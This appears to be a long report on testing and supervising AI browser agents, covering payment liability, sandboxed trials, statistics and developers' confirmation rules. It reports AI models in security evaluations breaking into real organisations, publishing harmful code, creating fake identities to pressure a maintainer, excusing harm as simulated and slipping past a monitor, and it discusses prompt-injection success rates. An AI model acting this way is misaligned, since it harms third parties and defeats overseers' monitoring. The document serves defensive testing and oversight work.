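Under US law, a cardholder's liability for a payment depends largely on whether they authorised it. Federal law limits liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, and many issuers waive even that. Regulation Z, which implements the law, defines unauthorised use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit.

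The customer in Zenity's scenario would receive no benefit, because the goods go to the attacker. It is less clear who used the card. If the attacker used it through a hijacked agent, the use looks unauthorised and the customer should owe at most $50. But a card issuer could argue that the customer had authorised the agent to shop and that the agent was the customer's own tool. The Ninth Circuit's description of Comet would partly support that argument, although the panel limited its holding to computer access.

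A customer who paid a fake shop by credit card may not need to answer this question. Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that never arrived, usually within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. Later charges the scammer makes with the stolen number should count as ordinary unauthorised use.

Debit cards give weaker protection. Regulation E covers unauthorised debit card transfers, but the holder's share of the loss can rise from $50 to $500 or more if they report a problem late. The rule generally excludes transfers by someone the holder gave the card or access details to, until the holder tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. But official guidance treats access obtained by fraud as unauthorised. Neither the rule nor the guidance was written for cases where a user willingly gives an AI assistant a card and a stranger then misdirects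 the assistant.

If the agent makes a mistake, such as ordering the wrong size, the customer will probably have to pay. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The customer depends mainly on the shop's returns policy.

### Who pays in the European Union

The EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused the card, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record showing that someone used the card correctly doesn't by itself prove that the customer authorised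 the payment.

EU banks must also usually ask for two proofs of identity for an online card payment, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to the amount and the recipient. An agent that enters a card number on a fake shop's site therefore shouldn't be able to complete the payment alone. Exceptions include many payments under €30 and some that the bank considers low risk. If the bank didn't require the check, the customer bears no loss unless they committed fraud.

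A customer who approves the payment on their phone has a weaker claim to a refund, even if the agent led them to a fake shop. The payment then probably counts as authorised, and the directive gives no general right to a refund for a purchase made under deception. In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on rules that require refunds for some frauds in which a criminal impersonates the customer's bank, but a fake shop wouldn't fit that description.

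Europeans have better protection when an agent orders the wrong thing from an honest shop. They can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove that the agent made a mistake. They may have to pay for the return, and some goods are excluded, such as perishable food and custom-made items.

The law is unsettled on whether giving an agent access to a card counts as gross negligence. A user who pasted a card number into an unknown agent and turned off every confirmation would have a weaker case than one who used a bank's limited token. Courts will also have to decide whether a user who told an agent to "buy headphones" consented to a purchase that planted text altered.

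### Claims against the shop or the AI company

After a customer's bank refunds a disputed online payment, card-network rules often let it recover the money from the shop's bank, which then charges the shop. An honest shop may lose both the goods and the money if an attacker directed the agent. A fake shop may have disappeared by then, leaving its payment company with the loss.

The customer could also try to recover money from the company that made the agent, since the Ninth Circuit left such claims open. The customer would have to show that the company broke a promise or failed to take reasonable care, and the agent's terms of use might limit any compensation. New EU product-liability rules treat software as a product, but they don't cover a purely financial loss such as an unwanted purchase.

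Signed mandates could make these disputes easier to settle. If the user signed for $60 headphones and the agent bought a $200 speaker, the record would help the user show that they hadn't approved the order. But if planted text had changed the cart before the user signed, the record could hurt the user, because the bank would have a valid signature on the order the attacker wanted.

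## Early trials with synthetic identities and isolated workspaces

A customer whose agent pays a fake shop may wait months to learn who bears the loss. Someone testing a new agent can avoid that problem by giving it no access to anything valuable. Nobody knows how often an agent will fail at a set of tasks until it has attempted many of them, so early trials should use only invented identities, empty accounts and machines that the tester can wipe.

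A synthetic identity is an invented person with their own mailbox, accounts and test data. LoginTrap, for example, used invented data. In banking, the phrase refers to fraud in which someone borrows money in the name of a person who doesn't exist, so a trial identity should never be used to apply for credit or go through an official identity check. An isolated workspace is a separate browser profile, virtual machine or remote computer with no real accounts and limited network access.

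### What each one protects

The synthetic identity protects real people's data and accounts. If the agent types an invented customer's password into a false login page, the attacker gets an account with nothing in it. The isolated workspace protects other systems, including the tester's files, an employer's network and strangers' websites.

| Setup | The agent gives away a password | The agent searches the computer for keys | The agent acts on a stranger's website |
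|---|---|---|---|
| Real accounts in an isolated workspace | A real account is at risk | It finds nothing of value | The network limits block it, except on permitted sites |
| Invented accounts on an everyday computer | Only an invented account is at risk | It may find real keys and cookies | Nothing blocks it |
| Invented accounts in an isolated workspace | Only an invented account is at risk | It finds nothing of value | The network limits block it, except on permitted sites |

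Suppose a tester signs in to their own mailbox from a disposable virtual machine. Wiping the machine afterwards deletes the cookies but can't recall a reset code the agent has already sent to someone. PocketOS had a similar problem when its agent, working in a test copy of the company's system, found a token for the live one.

An agent with an invented identity on an everyday laptop may be able to read real API keys in nearby files, even though its own accounts hold nothing of value. A separate browser profile is a poor workspace for a computer-use agent because the agent may be able to read the other profiles' files.

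Isolation also has to keep the agent away from both the tester's other systems and everyone else's. In two incidents that came to light in July 2026, other people's systems were not safe, although the testers' own were.

### Anthropic's tests and the open internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. The models ran without the usual misuse filters because the tests were meant to measure their full capabilities.

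Anthropic intended the environments to have no internet access, and Claude was told in its prompts that they had none. But a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. Anthropic kept its sensitive internal systems and customer data on separate infrastructure that the tests couldn't reach.

The disclosure covered six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 registered its own email address and an account on a public software registry, then published harmful code there. Fifteen real systems ran the code, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's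 application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The shared company name shows how invented data can lead an agent to a real victim. *Addressing Recent Incidents* says Irregular's staff usually check whether a fictional name belongs to a real company or website, but missed this little-known domain. Irregular now recommends rechecking names before every run because people constantly register new domains. A simpler precaution is to use addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

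Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the break-ins as they happened. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found the three incidents, in a review that covered 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

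In a letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers to him suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, because even Anthropic's first search for them missed one, from January. Anthropic (2026) reported this fourth incident in September, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

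In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude appeared to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. By September, it had changed its explanation, concluding that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue and were reckless about possible harm.

In one experiment, Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's run from partway through and changed what the model saw. Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site in about 69 per cent of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the site belonged to an established business barely changed the rate, to 67 per cent. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Being told what was off limits evidently affected Opus 4.7's behaviour much more than signs that the target was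 real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and verify the block before each evaluation. Prompts should state what is out of bounds, and should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that there is no internet, because a false claim of this kind may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. Testers should also use a live monitor that ends the run when the model goes out of bounds.

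### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident on 28 July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had allowed internet access so agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models.

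In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent).

In the most serious case, an agent proposed harmful code to a public software project, then created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. In its investigation, the institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

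The sandbox protected the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. However, its open internet connection left everyone outside the institute exposed. The institute's general security monitoring eventually flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often a browser agent would misbehave while collecting a bill. The agents had orders to break into a system, and some prompts misled them into believing that no permitted solution existed. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

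### Setting up a trial, step by step

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The advice is for organisations adopting any kind of agent, but much of it also suits someone testing a browser agent. Suppose the tester wants an agent that collects and pays electricity bills.

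**Mailbox and accounts.** The tester sets up a new mailbox for an invented customer, personally opens every other account in the trial with it, and keeps a list of those accounts. The mailbox must not use a real person's recovery address or phone number, because either could link it to real accounts. Both Mythos 5 and the agents in the UK test created accounts that nobody had planned, so any account not on the list is a sign of failure.

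Payment companies provide test card numbers that work only in their test systems and move no money. Live shops will refuse them, so payment trials need a copy of a shop connected to a test payment system. A real card with a low limit isn't a good substitute at this stage, because a fake shop could still collect its number.

The agent runs on a virtual machine or remote computer that the tester can delete. The machine should have no shared folders, shared clipboard or synchronised browser profile. Anthropic also tells its outside testers to keep the key used to connect to the model outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't read it.

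The network should refuse every connection except to a short allowlist of sites. The tester should enforce the list outside the agent's machine and try to open a forbidden site before each run, since nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had confirmed that the internet was closed. An allowlist offers less protection if it includes a site where anyone can post. GitHub would be a normal entry on a programmer's list, but agents in the UK test used it to reach strangers.

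Anthropic recommends a more demanding check, in which the model tries to escape the sandbox under close human supervision. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model should stop and report if it escapes.

A decoy credential is a false password, key or card number that no task requires. The tester puts unique decoys where real secrets tend to accumulate, such as settings files, old emails and saved logins. If someone tries to use a decoy, an alarm identifies it and therefore where it came from.

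An agent that opens a settings file for a good reason may read a decoy credential without doing anything wrong. It fails the test if it tries to sign in with the decoy or sends it elsewhere. In a sealed environment, the tester also has to provide a copy of the service that the decoy appears to open, or using the decoy will never trigger an alert.

The government guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs. The logs should record what the browser and network did as well as the agent's own description of its actions. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

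The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice in July calling for a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. That would be too slow for many browser tasks, since PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A tester should set the machine to stop automatically when a decoy triggers an alert or the agent tries to reach a forbidden site.

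The agent also needs a way to give up. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a stranger's systems.

After each run, the tester restores the machine from a saved copy and returns the accounts to their original state, including the mailbox, shopping baskets and anything the agent has stored in its memory. Without a reset, one run can affect the next, as happened in the UK test. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there, possibly during earlier runs.

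When the trial ends, the tester signs out of every session, removes each OAuth grant, deletes the keys and closes the accounts. Changing the passwords isn't enough, because some tokens would still work. Under the government guidance, credentials should preferably expire when the job is complete, which also covers any the tester forgets to revoke. The decoys can stay active for a few more weeks, since a late alarm would show that somebody had copied one.

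Before the first run, the tester should decide what counts as a failure, how many clean runs the agent needs and which actions it may not take during the trial. A tester who sets these conditions after seeing the results may be tempted to excuse a failure.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent completes 300 runs without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent.

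If an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent confidence limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An agent with a failure rate above 0.99 per cent would have less than a one in twenty chance of completing 300 clean runs. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trial can't show that.

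The last column of the table uses a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so this rate is near the upper end of what it observed.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance that an agent failing once in 10,000 runs would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.0% |
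| 300 | 0.99% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 90.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 74.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

A tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent, about ten times as many as for 1 per cent. If each run and reset takes five minutes, one machine needs a little over ten days. If the agent fails once, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total for the same limit. After a change to the model, its instructions or its tools, the tester should restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

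Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per task can be too high, depending on how much harm a failure could do. A user who gives an agent ten tasks a day will reach 1,000 tasks in 100 days, with about a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's future work. Suppose a tester writes 30 tasks and repeats each one 100 times. If the 3,000 runs are independent and all clean, they support a failure rate of no more than about 0.1 per cent on those 30 tasks. But they cover only 30 kinds of task, so by the same formula the agent could still fail on up to 9.5 per cent of untested kinds. Repeating the same tasks more often doesn't solve this, as LoginTrap's nine attempts per page showed.

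Scripted runs are an even poorer guide to hostile conditions, because an attacker doesn't choose pages at random. In Hossen's test of access approvals, the agents had no failures in 92 runs with harmless text. Those runs alone would have supported an upper limit of about 3.2 per cent on the failure rate, but the same agents failed every time with planted text.

Adding planted text to the script helps, but a real attacker can keep revising an attack until it works. Anthropic's September assessment used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour in a simulation of the earlier incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says a fixed environment would probably have produced lower rates.

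A tester should report ordinary runs separately from runs with attacks, and have someone else revise the attacks between rounds. If no attack succeeds in a round, that result supports a limit on the risk only from similar attacks.

### Objections to invented trials

**A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better.** METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thought this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's safety assessment of Opus 4.6.

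A model may also behave worse when it thinks a situation is fake. In every run of Anthropic's simulations that included a severely harmful action, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. During training, Mythos 5 noted that paying for a ticket with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, but did so anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It gave the same justification for guessing passwords, resetting other accounts' passwords and bypassing login pages on some computer-use tasks that had no working solution. Such episodes made up about 0.025 per cent of its training.

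An agent that recognises a trial as artificial may behave better or worse than it would with real accounts. Testers can make the setting more realistic and vary the clues that it is a test to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They should still count a failure that the agent excuses as "only a simulation", because Mythos 5 made the same excuse while acting on real systems. A trial without failures is harder to interpret, which is one reason to introduce real accounts gradually.

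Invented accounts lack the clutter of real ones. A new mailbox may hold 20 messages, while a real one holds years of receipts, duplicate invoices, forgotten passwords and conversations that make sense only to the people in them. In a real mailbox, the agent therefore has more chances to choose the wrong message or find a secret. Testers can add years of invented mail, but they will mostly include the kinds of clutter they thought of. They should not have a language model write all of it, because Anthropic warns that such messages can reveal that an environment is simulated.

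Trials should also include some long runs, even though they are expensive. Each of the runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular found that the trouble usually started after hundreds of steps. A trial that stops every task after a few minutes would miss such failures.

**Many sites forbid false accounts.** A good purpose doesn't give a tester permission to break a site's rules. False accounts can also waste real people's time, such as when a seller answers an invented customer. After the UK incident, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service, and the institute had to help it clean up. Testers can use a copy of the site, ask its owner for permission or use an official test service. Otherwise, they can wait until the agent is ready for a real account, opened in the tester's own name with true details,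 provided the site allows agents.

### From local copies to low-value real accounts

The government guidance recommends widening an agent's access in phases, and reducing it again after failures. A summary from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that organisations should limit agents to low-risk tasks. For a browser agent, the phases could look like this:

| Stage | What is real | What the stage can reveal | Condition for moving on |
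|---|---|---|---|
| Local copies of websites | Nothing outside the test machine | Responses to false login pages, planted text, decoys and impossible tasks | The planned number of clean runs, counted separately for ordinary and hostile conditions |
| Test sites whose owners have agreed | The network, the site's software and its sign-in checks | Problems with one-time codes, expired sessions, pop-ups and changing pages | Another full set of clean runs, and proof that every session and token can be revoked |
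| Low-value real accounts | The account and the company behind it, with little to lose | Ordinary clutter, real messages and unexpected requests | A review of the logs and a new decision for each further account |

Local copies are the right place for the most hostile tests, because a successful attack can't spread beyond them. They are also the right place to test impossible tasks. Real websites break and real users ask for things that can't be done, so a tester needs to know whether the agent will stop. Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents are more likely to exceed their limits when there isn't one. However, it has added an exercise with impossible tasks to its own testing before release.

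A local copy may still have unrealistic page addresses, as LoginTrap's did, and its login form may skip checks that a real site would make. A real site whose owner has agreed to the trial can provide realistic addresses and checks without exposing customers. The agreement should cover planted text and failed sign-ins as well as ordinary browsing, because the site's security staff could otherwise mistake the trial for an attack.

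A low-value account might be a second mailbox that can't reset any other account, or a shop account with no stored card and a $20 gift balance. If an agent has completed 300 clean runs and the tester then gives it 50 shopping tasks, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean about a 39 per cent chance of at least one failure, but the agent couldn't spend more than the $20. That chance of failure would be unacceptable for the user's main mailbox.

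If a decoy triggers an alarm or the agent goes outside its permitted sites, the tester should revoke its access and return it to local copies. A new version of the model should also start with local copies, even if the product keeps the same name.

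## Purchases, publishing and account changes: what three developers prohibit

Before a trial starts, the tester has to decide which actions the agent may not take. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish rules for their own browser agents that a tester could copy, but the three companies disagree about buying things, sending messages and opening accounts.

A confirmation requires the agent to pause until the user approves a specific action. A prohibited action is one the agent may not take even with the user's approval. OpenAI and Google also require the agent to hand some steps over to the user, which effectively prohibits the agent from doing those steps itself.

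### The rules in late 2026

The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and three OpenAI pages. Two of the OpenAI pages, the cloud-browser guide and *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, cover ChatGPT's own browsers. The third, the *Computer use* guide, is for developers who build their own agents, so ChatGPT may not follow it exactly.

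| Action | Claude in Chrome (12 November 2026) | ChatGPT's browsers (28 November 2026 unless another month is given) | Gemini in Chrome (26 August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Prohibited | Confirmed | Handed over |
| Trades | Prohibited | Not named; confirmed as a financial commitment | Not named; handed over as a financial transaction |
| Publishing and messages | Allowed in the default mode if an automated check finds no danger; confirmed in manual mode | Confirmed (messages, September; posts, June developer guide) | Confirmed |
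| Creating accounts | Prohibited | Not named; probably confirmed as an account commitment | Handed over |
| Changing passwords or recovery details | Not named; typing sensitive data needs confirmation | Last step of a password change handed over (June developer guide); recovery details not named | Not named; probably confirmed as a change to the user's data |
| Granting authorisations | Confirmed | Confirmed as a change to account permissions (September) | Not named; confirmed if it counts as submitting a form |
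| Permanent deletion | Confirmed | Confirmed (September) | Not named; probably confirmed as a change to the user's data |

Of the three developers, Anthropic has the strictest rules on money and the loosest on messages. Its guide doesn't list sending a message among the actions that always need approval, although it advises users to supervise Claude closely when it writes in their name. Users can't approve a $5 purchase but can approve an authorisation that might give another application access to a whole mailbox, which is hard to justify by the size of the possible loss.

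Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their rules during 2026. The 30 August version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed permanent deletion as prohibited, but by November a user could approve it. In July, OpenAI did not allow its cloud browser on sites that required a payment. It now lets the agent pay after the user confirms. A tester who copied either company's list in the summer would now have a stricter list than the company's current one.

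Google tries to have Gemini hand purchases over to the user but doesn't guarantee it. In its guide, Google says Gemini "may ask" the user to take over a purchase and "aims to ask" before it sends a message. Google also lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini could make.

### Where a company's own pages disagree

Anthropic's pages conflict on whether Claude may type sensitive data into a website. The permissions guide allows it with the user's approval. As of 21 November 2026, the safety page lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude is prohibited from doing, but also among the actions it confirms first. The conflict is about a year old, because *Using Claude in Chrome safely* already contained the prohibition in December 2025.

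The permissions guide may reconcile the two, since it prohibits handling card and ID data but lets the user approve other "potentially sensitive" information. The safety page doesn't make this distinction, so someone who had read only its list of prohibitions might leave Claude alone with a medical form, believing Claude couldn't fill it in.

The guide also contradicts itself about a mode called "Skip all approvals". It first says that in this mode Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions. It later says that granting authorisations, permanent deletion and two other kinds of action need explicit permission in every mode. It is safer to assume that the weaker protection applies.

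Google's pages differ on how auto browse handles social media posts. When the feature launched in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the user had to press the post button. Google's *The new era of browsing* said only that Gemini would either ask for confirmation or have the user finish the step. By August, Google listed "sending communications" among the actions that require confirmation, which may or may not include public posts.

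### Four questions to ask about an action

According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025), the company sorted Operator's actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse them. These criteria lead to three questions about an action, namely whether it can be undone, whether it reaches other people, and whether the possible loss is limited. The account takeovers shown in Comet suggest also asking whether the action gives the agent or a stranger lasting access.

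If all four answers are reassuring, the agent can act alone. If the action gives lasting access, the agent should not take it. Anything in between needs the user's confirmation, and should also be prohibited if the confirmation request can't show the user what is at stake.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Does it reach other people? | Is the loss bounded? | Does it give lasting access? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
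| Adding to a cart | Yes | No | Yes, nothing is spent | No | Allowed |
| Placing an order | Usually, by cancelling or returning it | Yes, the seller and whoever receives the parcel | Only with a spending cap | No, unless it starts a subscription or saves a card | Confirmed, with a cap |
| Publishing a post | Not fully, because others may have copied it | Yes | No | No | Confirmed, with the full text shown |
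| Changing a recovery address | Only while the owner can still sign in | Yes, whoever controls the new address | No | Yes | Prohibited |
| Making a private repository public | Not once someone has copied it | Yes, everyone | No | Yes, to the copies and to any working keys in them | Prohibited |

The first three questions have similar answers for the post and the repository (a store of a project's files and their history). But a person can read a whole post before approving it, while nobody can check years of old code in a confirmation window. A single forgotten key in that code could let a stranger into other systems. A confirmation window also doesn't let a person check what deleting a storage volume would destroy. At PocketOS, a one-line request to approve the deletion would not have shown that the backups were on the same volume.

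To undo an action, someone also has to notice it. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 mistakes, eight of which could be reversed within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. A reminder can be corrected in seconds, but a patient who relies on it may not notice the mistake until they have missed a dose.

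### Why account changes need a stricter rule

Supervising an agent's actions according to their immediate cost would be a mistake. A $60 order for the wrong headphones would then get closer supervision than a change to a recovery address, which costs nothing and looks like routine maintenance.

If the payment is capped, the order can cost at most $60. But a stranger who controls the recovery address can reset the password, remove the owner's address and keep the account. If the account is a mailbox, the stranger can also reset the accounts that depend on it. The loss depends on everything the account gives access to, which the agent cannot determine.

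The new recovery address also keeps working after the task ends. Clearing the cookies, ending the session and deleting the agent's workspace do not remove it. A buyer will probably notice a wrong order when the parcel or the bill arrives, but an attacker can leave a recovery address unused for months.

A ban on these changes inconveniences users very little, and few would give up an agent because of it. Someone might order things online every week but change a recovery address only once in several years, and doing it themselves takes a minute or two.

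Under OpenAI's developer guide, an agent must hand the last step of a password change to the user, but it may create an API key or change sharing settings once the user confirms. These two actions also give lasting access, so by the fourth question the agent should hand them over too.

An agent can create lasting access even when no attacker is involved. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with the new model, using simulated tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one case in which a user asked for an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and put it on a schedule. With real tools, the helper would have kept running every hour with those permissions. Serious cases like this were rare, at 34 in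 the whole set.

### How often agents ask when they should

A confirmation protects the user only if the agent requests it. OpenAI tested whether Operator did so on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. In January 2025, Operator requested confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI (2025) reported that a version based on a newer model reached 94 per cent that May, including every financial transaction in the test.

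OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the results for April 2026. GPT-5.5 asked for approval before all the financial transactions, 98 per cent of the high-stakes messages and 94 per cent of the other actions that needed it. The test sets may differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those for Operator, but they suggest that OpenAI had largely solved the problem for obvious payments and made little progress on less obvious cases, which would include many account changes.

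In September 2026, OpenAI published a harder test for GPT-6 Astra. The test placed models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and counted harmful outcomes. OpenAI ran it with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the model should ask for confirmation. ChatGPT users get the policy by default.

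| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It made less difference to Astra, which already made far fewer mistakes. But even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of about one in 23, although every task could be completed safely. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer. The result also shows why a perfect score on simple payments is weak evidence of how a model will handle confusing ones.

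### Whether people read what they approve

None of these tests measured how users respond when the agent asks for confirmation. If an agent asks before a fraction *r* of its wrong actions, and the user spots the mistake in a fraction *c* of those requests, confirmation stops a fraction *r* × *c* of the wrong actions.

Suppose an agent asks for confirmation 94 per cent of the time. A user who catches nine in ten of the mistakes they are asked about would stop about 85 per cent of all mistakes, and a user who catches half would stop 47 per cent. If the agent always asked, the second user would still stop only 50 per cent. At current rates, developers could probably prevent more harm by making requests easier to judge than by making agents ask slightly more often.

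OpenAI estimated in 2025 that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 per cent. If confirmations accounted for the whole reduction and the agent asked for them 92 per cent of the time, users would have to catch about 98 per cent of the mistakes they were shown, which seems optimistic if they have to answer twenty requests a day.

There is little direct evidence about people who use agents. The research on warnings that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite supports the worry only indirectly. Other evidence is anecdotal. For example, Futurism quoted an early Operator user who complained that it failed to ask for help when it clearly needed to. A controlled study would mix wrong actions into routine requests and count how many people approved them.

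More approval requests don't necessarily mean more protection. In Claude's manual mode, the user approves every action, but the newer side panel has an "Allow all for this website" button, which a tired user has an obvious reason to press. Claude then still asks before a few protected actions, such as downloading a file, but does everything else on that site without approval.

OpenAI's advice to developers seems better suited to how people behave. The agent should do as much safe work as it can, then ask immediately before the risky step, explaining what will happen, what data it will share and who will receive it. It can combine several imminent risky actions in one request, but shouldn't include vague future steps. This reduces interruptions and gives the user something specific to check.

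A good request can still fail if the action does more than the request describes, as probably happened in Zenity's takeover of a Claude account. Websites' own warnings aren't a reliable backup either, because OpenAI's developer guide lets an agent click through an "are you sure?" message if the user's original instruction allowed it.

OpenAI designed **watch mode** to keep the user's attention on the screen. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page. The feature could detect mouse movement but not whether the user was reading. OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT agent.

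It also conflicts with the main attraction of the newer products. OpenAI advertises that the cloud browser can keep working after the user closes their computer, and the browser stops only for a question, a sign-in or a confirmation. For Codex, OpenAI still advises users to stay present during account, security and payment steps. Google calls monitoring the most important protection for auto browse. Both companies now largely rely on users to remember to supervise the agent, which the software used to enforce.

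### What a success rate below 0.08 per cent means

Attention matters less if planted instructions almost never work. Anthropic reports that they succeed less than 0.08 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. That would be a very good result, but on its safety page the company doesn't give the number of attacks or define a success.

Take the rate as exactly 0.08 per cent and assume that each attack is independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attacks is then:

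1 − (1 − 0.0008)ⁿ

| Attacks | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% |
| 866 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% |

An outside tester would need to run 3,744 independent attacks with no successes to confirm, at 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the success rate is below 0.08 per cent.

The weakest assumption is that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If one attack in 1,250 worked every time and the others never worked, the average success rate would also be 0.08 per cent. Repeating one of the others would achieve nothing, but an attacker who searched for and found the one that works could use it against every user of the same version.

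The figure is also a rate per attack, not the risk per task that a user would want to know. Most web pages contain no attack, so the risk in an ordinary task should be far below 0.08 per cent. But if each of a company's million users met one attack, about 800 of the attacks would succeed at that rate.

The "Skip all approvals" setting turns off the automatic check on each action, so a user who chooses it may not be running the configuration Anthropic tested.

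OpenAI's results for Astra show how much the choice of test can matter. In the company's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, so about 0.21 per cent succeeded. Gray Swan, an outside security company, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions and estimated an 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 0.6 per cent per attempt, nearly three times the internal rate. The tests differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the error in OpenAI's figure, but it is a reason not to expect an internal rate to hold for attacks that someone else has chosen.

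### The case against prohibition, and the case for it

The most obvious objection is that prohibitions make the agent less useful. An agent that finds a flight and fills in the passenger details but can't pay leaves the user to finish the booking, perhaps after the price has changed. Someone whose disability makes websites hard to use may need help with exactly the steps the company prohibits.

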